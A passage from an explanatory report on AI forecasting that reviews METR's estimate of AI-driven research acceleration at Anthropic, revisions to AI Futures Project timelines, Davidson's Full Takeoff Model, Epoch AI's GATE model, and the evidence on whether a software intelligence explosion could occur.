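Three months later, new evidence tested the part of the model that the methods shared. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models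 for the work.

METR estimates a roughly twofold acceleration on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR considered two explanations. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

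METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

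Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It added that much of this material had more than one plausible interpretation.

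The uncertainty matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for forecasts. The policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 spans that threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already passed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

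Cotra also estimated how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work for the overall pace of progress to double. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software research depends on experiment compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so her rough estimate was ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

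Kokotajlo had put coding uplift at 2 in August. Cotra's figure covers all research labour, not just coding, but an uplift of 10 in Kokotajlo's formula would leave barely one doubling to go and move the date from May 2028 to about April 2027.

### The move to 2027

On 10 November the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. Nothing in the agreement between the three methods had indicated that this would happen.

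All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and means an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to have. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50%. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change.

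Simple extrapolations of research taste, staff surveys and the share of tasks that Anthropic had automated gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Among the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was February 2027. That date moved later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026.

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from runs to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and if the equations are wrong, some of those runs may match the acceleration for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations don't depend on those runs, though they rely heavily on evidence from one company.

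Better equations moved the forecast date five years later in December 2025, but within eleven months a higher estimate of the current speed of research had moved it most of the way back.

### Twice the speed or a tenth of the requirement

Doubling the pace of progress halves the remaining time. In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was 41 months away, so doubling the pace would have brought it about 20 months closer. At the old rate of 13-fold a year, a tenfold cut in the effective compute requirement would have brought it 11 months closer. The requirement would have had to fall about 80-fold to match the effect of doubling the pace.

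The order is reversed for Kokotajlo, whose median was only 15 months away. Doubling the pace would save him seven or eight months, but cutting the requirement tenfold would save more if it is still at least tenfold away. The growth rate matters more than the requirement when the milestone is distant, but the difference shrinks as the milestone gets closer.

The actual revisions were larger than this arithmetic implies because the authors expect the acceleration to continue. Better AI will speed up progress further if AI is causing most of the acceleration, but if the cause lies elsewhere, progress may stay at twice the old speed.

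Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments was a likely cause. This is different from training computation, where METR had ruled out faster growth. He also pointed out that faster AI research does not show that AI will soon match experts in other fields, where progress may depend on collecting data outside the laboratory. Naam found that horizons on real work inside OpenAI have grown more slowly than benchmarks predict, which lends some support to this point.

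*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a variant of the November model to estimate how much this objection changes the forecast date. The variant separates two parts of research taste. One is judging whether a small experiment will work at full scale, which researchers can check fairly easily. The other is judging whether a better score reflects something of real value, which is much harder to check. The variant predicts that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in June 2027 if it improves equally fast at both, or in February 2029 if it improves a sixth as fast at the second.

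## The Full Takeoff Model: the compute gap between partial and full automation

A date for full automation does not show how much warning people would get. AI might do a fifth of all mental work for twenty years before it can do the rest, or for only a few months. Tom Davidson designed the Full Takeoff Model, a 2023 extension of Cotra's biological anchors, to estimate this interval. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, published by Open Philanthropy, reports a median of about three years. When Davidson cut the median compute requirement by a factor of 100,000, full automation came almost ten years earlier, but the interval shrank by only slightly more than one year.

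### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human ability. Davidson measured it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Cognitive tasks include a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. He chose 20% because one success, such as driverless cars, might account for 5%, while AI that could do 50% might already be transforming the economy.

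Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and 20% automation 10^32. The difference of four orders of magnitude is the effective FLOP gap. He thought any gap from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. A comparison with human brains gives an estimate of about two orders of magnitude. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, and he extrapolated this "heroically" to 120 points for a brain ten times as large. But this comparison treats ability as a single scale. AI may be far better at some tasks than at others, so it could automate the easiest fifth of tasks long before the rest.

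### A worked example

Let R be the effective compute needed for full automation, C the amount in today's largest training run, and G its growth in orders of magnitude a year. If G is constant,

time until takeoff starts = (log10(R / C) − gap) / G

length of takeoff = gap / G

An error in R changes when takeoff starts but not how long it lasts. With a gap of four orders of magnitude and G = 1, takeoff lasts four years. Widening the gap by another factor of ten adds one year.

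Feedback shortens both the four-year and five-year estimates of takeoff. As AI takes over research tasks, software and chips improve faster, and a growing economy can spend more on training. Davidson compared his simulations with a simple calculation in which the speed of progress is 1/x, where x is the share of tasks that people still do. Over takeoff, x falls from 0.8 to zero and averages 0.4, so takeoff lasts 40% as long as it would without feedback. This reduces four years to 1.6 and five years to two. The full simulations also showed takeoff speeding up about 2.5 times.

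The next table starts eight orders of magnitude short of full automation, with G = 1 and a compute gap of four orders of magnitude. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out any speedup from AI before takeoff begins.

| Case | Years until takeoff | Length of takeoff | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| With feedback | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Gap ten times wider | 3 | 2 | 5 |
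| Requirement ten times higher | 5 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Requirement a million times higher | 10 | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| Growth rate halved | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |

A wider compute gap makes takeoff longer but full automation earlier, because AI starts helping with research sooner. Davidson found the same trade-off in the full model. Halving the growth rate delays full automation almost as much as a millionfold error in the requirement, and it also doubles the length of takeoff.

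### The simulations

Without help from AI, Davidson expected effective compute to grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, falling to 0.4 once the largest training run could no longer take a bigger share of the world's AI chips. At those rates, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about eight years. Additional obstacles in the full model raised the estimate to 12 years, and AI's help reduced it to five.

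Davidson then ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations. He took the compute requirement from Cotra's distribution and raised it by one order of magnitude, because automating every cognitive task is harder than reaching transformative AI. Most other inputs varied between a conservative and an aggressive value, with correlations between inputs. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This excluded many combinations that paired a wide gap with a low requirement, and it reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

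An aggressive version used a lower distribution of requirements. The lengths below cover only simulations that reached full automation by 2100.

| Result | Percentile | Median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 10th | 2029 | 2027 |
| | 50th | 2043 | 2033 |
| | 90th | 2100 or later | 2054 |
| Length of takeoff | 10th | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
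| | 50th | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| | 90th | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |

Takeoff within AI research was slower, with medians of 4.3 and 3.7 years. In some simulations, research was easier to automate than other work, so AI had already automated much of that research by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy.

Davidson's personal estimates had the same median of three years but a wider spread, from about four months at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th. He allowed for sudden jumps in ability and for delays in gathering data and putting AI to use, none of which the simulations included.

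### Which inputs mattered most

Davidson also varied the inputs one at a time. His summary ranks them by how much they affect the length of takeoff but doesn't give the size of each effect. The right-hand column shows the values he used or effects he reported elsewhere.

| Rank | Input | Value or reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute needed for full automation | 10^36 FLOP |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | 4 orders of magnitude (1 to 8) |
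| 3 | Loss from adding researchers in parallel | Doubling effort less than doubles progress |
| 4 | Returns to software research | 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative spending |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | Allowing for this cut the median takeoff from 4 years to 3 |
| 6 | How far tasks AI cannot do hold back research | Substitution parameter of about −0.5 |
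| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace training | Could lower the training requirement by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude |

The compute requirement comes first, even though it cancels out of the simple formula, because G varies in the full model. If the requirement is low, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so a developer can cross much of the gap in a year or two by taking a larger share. If the requirement is high, that share is already near its limit by then and growth has slowed. A low requirement also rules out a wide gap, since the gap cannot exceed the distance from today's AI to full automation.

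Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanied the report, calls this analysis "superficial". The analysis also misses combinations such as a high requirement with a wide gap. Davidson thought avoiding full automation before 2060 would probably take both a high requirement and a narrow gap.

### Inputs that are out of date

These results date from 2023, and actual growth has since exceeded several of the model's inputs. Like Cotra, Davidson assumed that software efficiency would double about every two and a half years, which was far too slow. He expected that once investors saw AI's potential, spending on AI chips and chip performance per dollar would each double about every three years. Together, these would make the computing power added each year 1.6 times the previous year's. The actual multiple is now 2.5. The largest training run he cited used 3 × 10^24 FLOP,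 less than a hundredth of the computation used for Grok 4. In Crox's re-run of the model, correcting the growth rates alone brought full automation forward by several years.

One change, however, leaves less scope for the very short takeoffs that depend on using a larger share of the world's chips. Davidson estimated that the largest training run could still increase its share by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and leading developers have since made part of that increase.

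### GATE

Two years later, Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) put similar ideas into a standard model of the world economy. Davidson had chosen growth rates for investment by hand, whereas GATE calculates the investment that would give people the most benefit from consumption over time. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. In a review for Epoch AI, Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE handled the step from AI earnings to new chip factories better than earlier models.

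Epoch AI's documentation gives GATE's default requirement as 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that both models take their requirement from biological anchors, so their similarity is not independent evidence for it.

GATE instead defines the gap as a share, 55% by default, of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the requirement. At that share, the gap is 5.9 orders of magnitude for the default requirement, 4 for the lowest and 8.4 for the highest. An error in the requirement therefore changes both when takeoff starts and how long it lasts.

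Epoch AI's announcement gives no single date for full automation, but it reports that even with conservative inputs, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The default simulation is much faster, with world output growing by 23% a year in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on the model, call this result "extremely unlikely" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. The simulation also puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 25 times what companies spend even now, so its date for full automation deserves little weight.

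Based on experience with the model, Epoch AI named the requirement, the gap, and the returns to chip and software research as the inputs that matter most. It said a full sensitivity analysis would follow.

### How easily AI replaces human work

In both models, progress depends partly on how well plentiful AI labour on some tasks makes up for scarce human labour on others. The substitution parameter ρ measures this, and values further below zero mean that human tasks hold output back more. If AI automates a share a of tasks, people can move to the remaining ones, which multiplies effective labour by at least 1 / (1 − a). With unlimited AI labour, the most it can rise by is

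1 / (1 − a)^(1 − 1/ρ)

The table applies this formula to the values used in the two models.

| ρ | Half of tasks automated | 90% automated |
|---|---|---|
| −5 (GATE's lowest value) | 2.3 times | 16 times |
| −0.65 (GATE's default) | 5.8 times | 345 times |
| −0.5 (Davidson's best guess) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| −0.2 (GATE's highest value) | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |

At 90% automation, the highest figure is about 60,000 times the lowest. Computing power would run out well before the largest gains could be reached, but the size of the boost from partial automation still depends on ρ.

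The evidence for ρ is also indirect. GATE's default comes from economy-wide estimates of how well capital replaces labour. For AI research, ρ should measure how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that estimates range from not at all to easily.

Potlogea and Ho report that even with much lower values of ρ, economic growth usually still accelerated sharply within the first five years of the simulation. With the default inputs, growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated 30% of tasks. They then assumed together that workers could not switch tasks, that investors doubted full automation was possible, and that AI developers captured only part of the value of their research. Growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation, and it passed 30% around full automation.

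This robustness comes partly from GATE's default assumption that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Once it can, human tasks no longer limit output, so ρ stops mattering. If people always had to do 5% of tasks and ρ were −5, unlimited AI could raise effective labour at most 36-fold.

Delays in moving data could also stop automation earlier. The technical paper *GATE* (2025) cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that these delays could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. GATE does not model this limit. With its default inputs, better software can reduce the computation needed by at most four orders of magnitude and longer thinking by another two and a half, so full automation still takes a training run of at least 10^30 actual FLOP. A hard limit below that would prevent full automation regardless of investment.

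### Years or decades

Among Davidson's simulations that reach full automation, four in five had a takeoff of less than eight years, and only about one in a hundred had one of more than 28. The next table applies the simple formula to his full range for the gap, at his original growth rate, the current one, and the slow rate that would follow if spending levelled off and algorithmic progress slowed too. The figures in brackets include his 2.5-fold speed-up from feedback.

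| Growth in effective compute | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 | Gap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times a year | 3.6 years (1.4) | 14 years (5.7) | 29 years (11) |
| 2.5 times a year | 2.5 years (1.0) | 10 years (4.0) | 20 years (8.0) |
| 15 times a year | 0.9 years (0.3) | 3.4 years (1.4) | 6.8 years (2.7) |

At the current growth rate, even the widest gap takes less than seven years to cross without feedback. Takeoff lasts for decades only if the gap is wide, growth slows sharply and AI gives little help with research. The brackets in the last row may be somewhat too low, because AI's help with research probably already contributes to current growth.

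Whether takeoff lasts months or years is much less certain. At the current rate with feedback, Davidson's range for the gap implies a takeoff of four months to almost three years. A government that needs two years to pass and enforce a law would have enough time only at the upper end of that range.

The visible warning could also be shorter than the takeoff these models measure. Companies take time to adopt new technology, so AI that could add $10 trillion a year to world output might not do so for years. Davidson thought it plausible that AI able to kill everyone would exist before AI had actually added that much.

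## The software intelligence explosion: returns to research near one

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both let the world's stock of AI chips grow. Chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff lasting only months would have to come mostly from better software. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software, the improved software does more research on the same chips, and progress keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, warns that such an explosion would undermine most proposals for governing AI, because they rely on tracking and regulating hardware.

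Whether an explosion happens depends on the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Published central estimates lie between about 0.8 and 4, so a twofold error can reverse the conclusion.

### Where the threshold comes from

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers of a given quality the existing chips can run. Research labour is L, and software improves at

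growth rate of S = a × L^λ / S^β

where a is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to parallel labour. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they partly duplicate one another's work. As in the AI Futures Model, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Once AI does all the research, L grows in proportion to S. Replacing L with S gives

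growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Software progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and slows if r is below 1.

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β. When software improves at a steady rate, the extra labour exactly makes up for the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of S. Rearranging gives

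r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research input

### Ten times more labour, or a slightly higher r

Suppose λ is 0.3 and, after AI takes over the research, software's first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.8, each later doubling takes 5% longer than the one before, and if r is 1.2, each takes 3% less time. Starting with ten times as much labour multiplies the speed of progress by 10^0.3, or about two, so every doubling takes about half as long.

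| Improvement in software | r = 0.8 | r = 0.8, ten times the labour | r = 1.2 | r = 1.2, ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousandfold | 13 months | 6 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| Millionfold | 34 months | 17 months | 15 months | 7 months |
| 10^12-fold | 11 years | 5.5 years | 22 months | 11 months |
| 10^24-fold | 98 years | 49 years | 28 months | 14 months |

Starting labour affects how long progress takes, but only r determines whether progress slows down or accelerates. A millionfold increase in starting labour would make progress in the first column only 63 times faster, and that progress would still slow down. With r at 1.2, the doubling times add up to a finite total, as they did in the AI 2027 model, and the formula reaches infinity after 29 months.

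Whether r is above or below one matters much less over the first few orders of magnitude of improvement. For a thousandfold improvement, having ten times more labour helps more than raising r from 0.8 to 1.2. If that improvement came within a year, society would have little reason to care whether the formula eventually reaches infinity. The two cases differ enormously only after many orders of magnitude, and software may reach its physical limits before then.

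### Measuring r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares estimates of r from several fields, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the last two in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, using the number of published papers to measure research input. They point out that this is a poor measure because counting papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a design feature of current language models that came from computer vision.

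Estimates of r depend even more on how they treat computing power. Researchers have had more chips for experiments every year, and some of the progress credited to the researchers may be due to the chips. In a software explosion, the supply of chips stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computation accounts for about two thirds of research input, so AI labour can increase only the remaining third. This cuts r by a factor of three and puts all their estimates below 1.

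The next table shows r for four rates of software improvement. The middle column attributes all of the improvement to researchers and assumes their number grows about 2.4 times a year. The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's method and their growth rates for staff and computation at OpenAI.

| Software improvement a year | r, crediting researchers only | r, allowing for experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
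| 2 times | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 times | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 times | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 50 times | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At the best guess, whether r falls above or below the threshold depends on the choice of method. Epoch AI notes that many earlier analyses used rates of software progress that were too low, so correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. But those analyses also ignored innovations that help more at larger scales of training, which would add less once the number of chips stopped growing.

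*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* measures the fall in the computation required to run an AI at a given level of performance, which is closer to what the loop depends on. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The paper also adds a second condition, that AI must take over new kinds of research task quickly enough to keep the tasks left to humans from holding back the rest. The estimated return for this condition is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

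Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the paper's simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The 49% is not a probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

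### How quick and how big

The most detailed forecast of such an explosion is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They start from an AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but progress speeds up much less because of duplicated work and limited computing power. Surveys of researchers and a simple economic model suggested software progress would be 10 to 28 times as fast as before. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32.

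They began their estimate of r with computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficiency gains also make AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No larger hardware to develop new algorithms for | 1.7 |
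| Easy improvements used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments were mostly judgement calls, and a different choice at one step could have moved the median across the threshold. Davidson and Houlden cut r by a quarter to account for the lack of new experiment compute, arguing that growth in computing power had not increased the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. If they had cut it by two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill do, the median would have been about 0.5.

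The last step assumes that software improves tenfold every two years until 2030. If it instead improves tenfold every year, which is Epoch AI's newer best guess, the deduction would double and leave r at about 0.7. But faster progress could also justify a higher estimate of r before the deduction.

Davidson and Houlden ran a Monte Carlo simulation with no growth in chips. They found a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress means a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is how much chips and software together have recently added each year. They assume software supplied half of that progress, so making three years of overall progress in one year would require software to improve at six times its recent pace.

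The 60% figure is close to even odds because the main inputs are close to their thresholds. If r is 1 and limits are far away, the initial speed-up must exceed six, and the median estimate is eight. The required speed-up falls as r rises. A factor-of-two error in the initial speed-up halves or doubles the length of the explosion, as in the labour example.

Eth and Davidson had named training time and computing power for experiments as the two main obstacles to an explosion. Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of training time by letting some software improvements go toward shortening training runs, and the results hardly changed. When they modelled AI's help as growing gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. That version also used a higher r and more distant limits, so the gradual start does not explain the whole increase.

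### How far software can improve

Software cannot improve forever, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator think like a person. Davidson and Houlden put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates research. They estimate that training the first AI to do this would be 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and they allow another 4 to 10 for improvements on human learning, such as better data, more training for a brain of the same size, and copies that share what they know directly.

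In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, acceleration lasts for less than two of them, and progress keeps slowing after that. The steady decline is also an assumption, and returns could instead collapse much earlier or stay high until just before the limit.

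One reader argued that the range for the limit was far too narrow given how little is known. Davidson and Houlden guessed, for example, that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm were worth a factor of 3 to 30. The reader asked why the factor could not be 300 or three million, since the known laws of physics barely restrict it. The reader also worried that a long paper with a simulation would make guesses look like evidence.

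Davidson agreed that the uncertainty was much larger than his range implied, and that a wider range would put more weight on very dramatic explosions. He did not think this made the model wrong, because the size of an explosion is that uncertain. He also defended the estimates as better than nothing. Many technologies have never gained ten orders of magnitude in efficiency, which he took as a reason to expect r to fall below 1 before software gained that much. After the exchange, he added stronger warnings about guesswork to the paper.

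The estimate for ten years of progress in one year depends on the limit much more than the estimate for three years does. When another reader removed the limit from the model, the chance of ten years of progress in one rose from about 20% to 60%. The limit had lowered the chance of three years in one by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The three-year estimate would thus survive if the limit were a million times further away than Davidson and Houlden assumed, but the ten-year estimate would not. If the limit were much closer than they assumed, both estimates could be wrong, because even three years of progress requires three orders of magnitude of room.

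### A test based on research judgement

Davidson and Houlden convert every software improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers. The AI Futures Project considers this unnatural and expects improvements in research taste, the judgement about which experiments to run, to drive any explosion. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* therefore tests whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the one before. The test assumes that AI has fully automated research and then improves only in taste, with no better coding and no new chips.

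Whether each doubling comes faster than the last depends on how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than typical ones, how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median run, so progress slows. But the doublings get faster in 38% of runs, and 17% of runs are at least as explosive as the AI 2027 scenario, where each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

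In the equations above, each doubling of AI's contribution takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which gives a value of r for each result. Doublings that each take 20% longer than the last imply an r of about 0.8, and AI 2027's doublings imply an r of about 2. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 implies doublings that each take 11% less time. The two medians, about 0.8 and 1.2, fall on opposite sides of the threshold at r = 1, but both groups give substantial probability to each outcome.

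Takeoff could still be fast even if progress would slow down when only research taste improved. The full AI Futures Model also includes better coding and a growing supply of chips, both of which make progress faster than the taste-only test implies. Explosive runs are also more common when coding is automated early, because some of the same inputs speed up research both before and after automation. Among runs that automate coding by 2027, 35% are more explosive than the AI 2027 scenario.

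### Whether experiments need more chips

The strongest objection to a software explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, and a million AI researchers could propose far more ideas than the available chips could test. How much this matters depends on the substitution parameter ρ, which here measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If the two have equal weight and ρ is below zero, unlimited labour without more computing power can make research at most 2^(1/|ρ|) times as fast.

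| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 109 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 32 times | 1,000 times | No maximum |

Unless ideas get easier to find, any negative ρ eventually stops the explosion, because research speed approaches a ceiling while new ideas keep getting harder to find. But the height of the ceiling is extremely sensitive to ρ when ρ is near zero. Moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling 32-fold. That is more than the whole range for the initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's model, which sets ρ to exactly zero.

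Estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. Economists measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. A laundry-appliance factory has no equivalent of an AI researcher learning the same thing from a much smaller experiment.

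Davidson thinks a maximum speed-up of less than ten times is implausible, and that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The bottleneck would then have little effect at first but could become severe after several orders of magnitude. He puts the chance that software alone raises effective compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10% to 40%.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. If an AI of a given ability needs half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that better algorithms do not allow more of these if the largest models use all the computation available. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's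 supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how well computing power substitutes for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought far more computing power per employee. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). Labour and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, they are complements, which means that a shortage of either limits the value of the other.

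Whitfill and Wu's basic version gave a σ of 2.58, which means there is no hard bottleneck and an explosion would need only λ greater than β. They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. In that case an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and human researchers could then have started one without AI.

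So the same data suggest either almost no bottleneck or an almost total one, depending on what counts as an input. There are also only 27 yearly observations, from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would mean that experiments used nine times as much compute as training.

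That is a 27-fold error, but it would not affect the estimates if it had been the same every year, because the regression uses logarithms and a constant factor changes only the intercept. A ratio that drifted over the decade would change the slope, which is σ. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

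A comment on Davidson's argument raises a different problem for the hard-bottleneck view. Since 2012, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, but research labour by only three or four. If the two were strict complements, one would have been in large surplus for most of that time, and it would be a coincidence for them to be in balance just as AI begins to supply the labour. This counts against the view that raw computing power strictly limits progress, but less against the view that frontier experiments do, because their number did not grow in the same way.

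### Whether the loop is already strong enough

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid having to choose a value for ρ. They multiply three responses around the loop: how much software improves with research effort, how much more capable AI becomes with better software, and how much research effort rises with more capable AI. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

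Cunningham and colleagues set the response of software efficiency to research inputs at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the response of AI capabilities to effective compute from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. On these figures, the feedback loop is strong enough for a software intelligence explosion if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity over a period in which its models improved by 16 points, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high.

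Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on the rate of software progress. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, while research inputs have only tripled, the first response is 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7% a point, below the reported gain of 9%. They also expect the gain per point to rise as AI gets better at research.

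Even a loop that passes the threshold may produce only a short burst of progress. AI might greatly improve the parts of training that are easy to check but not the others, until those others make up most of the cost. Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

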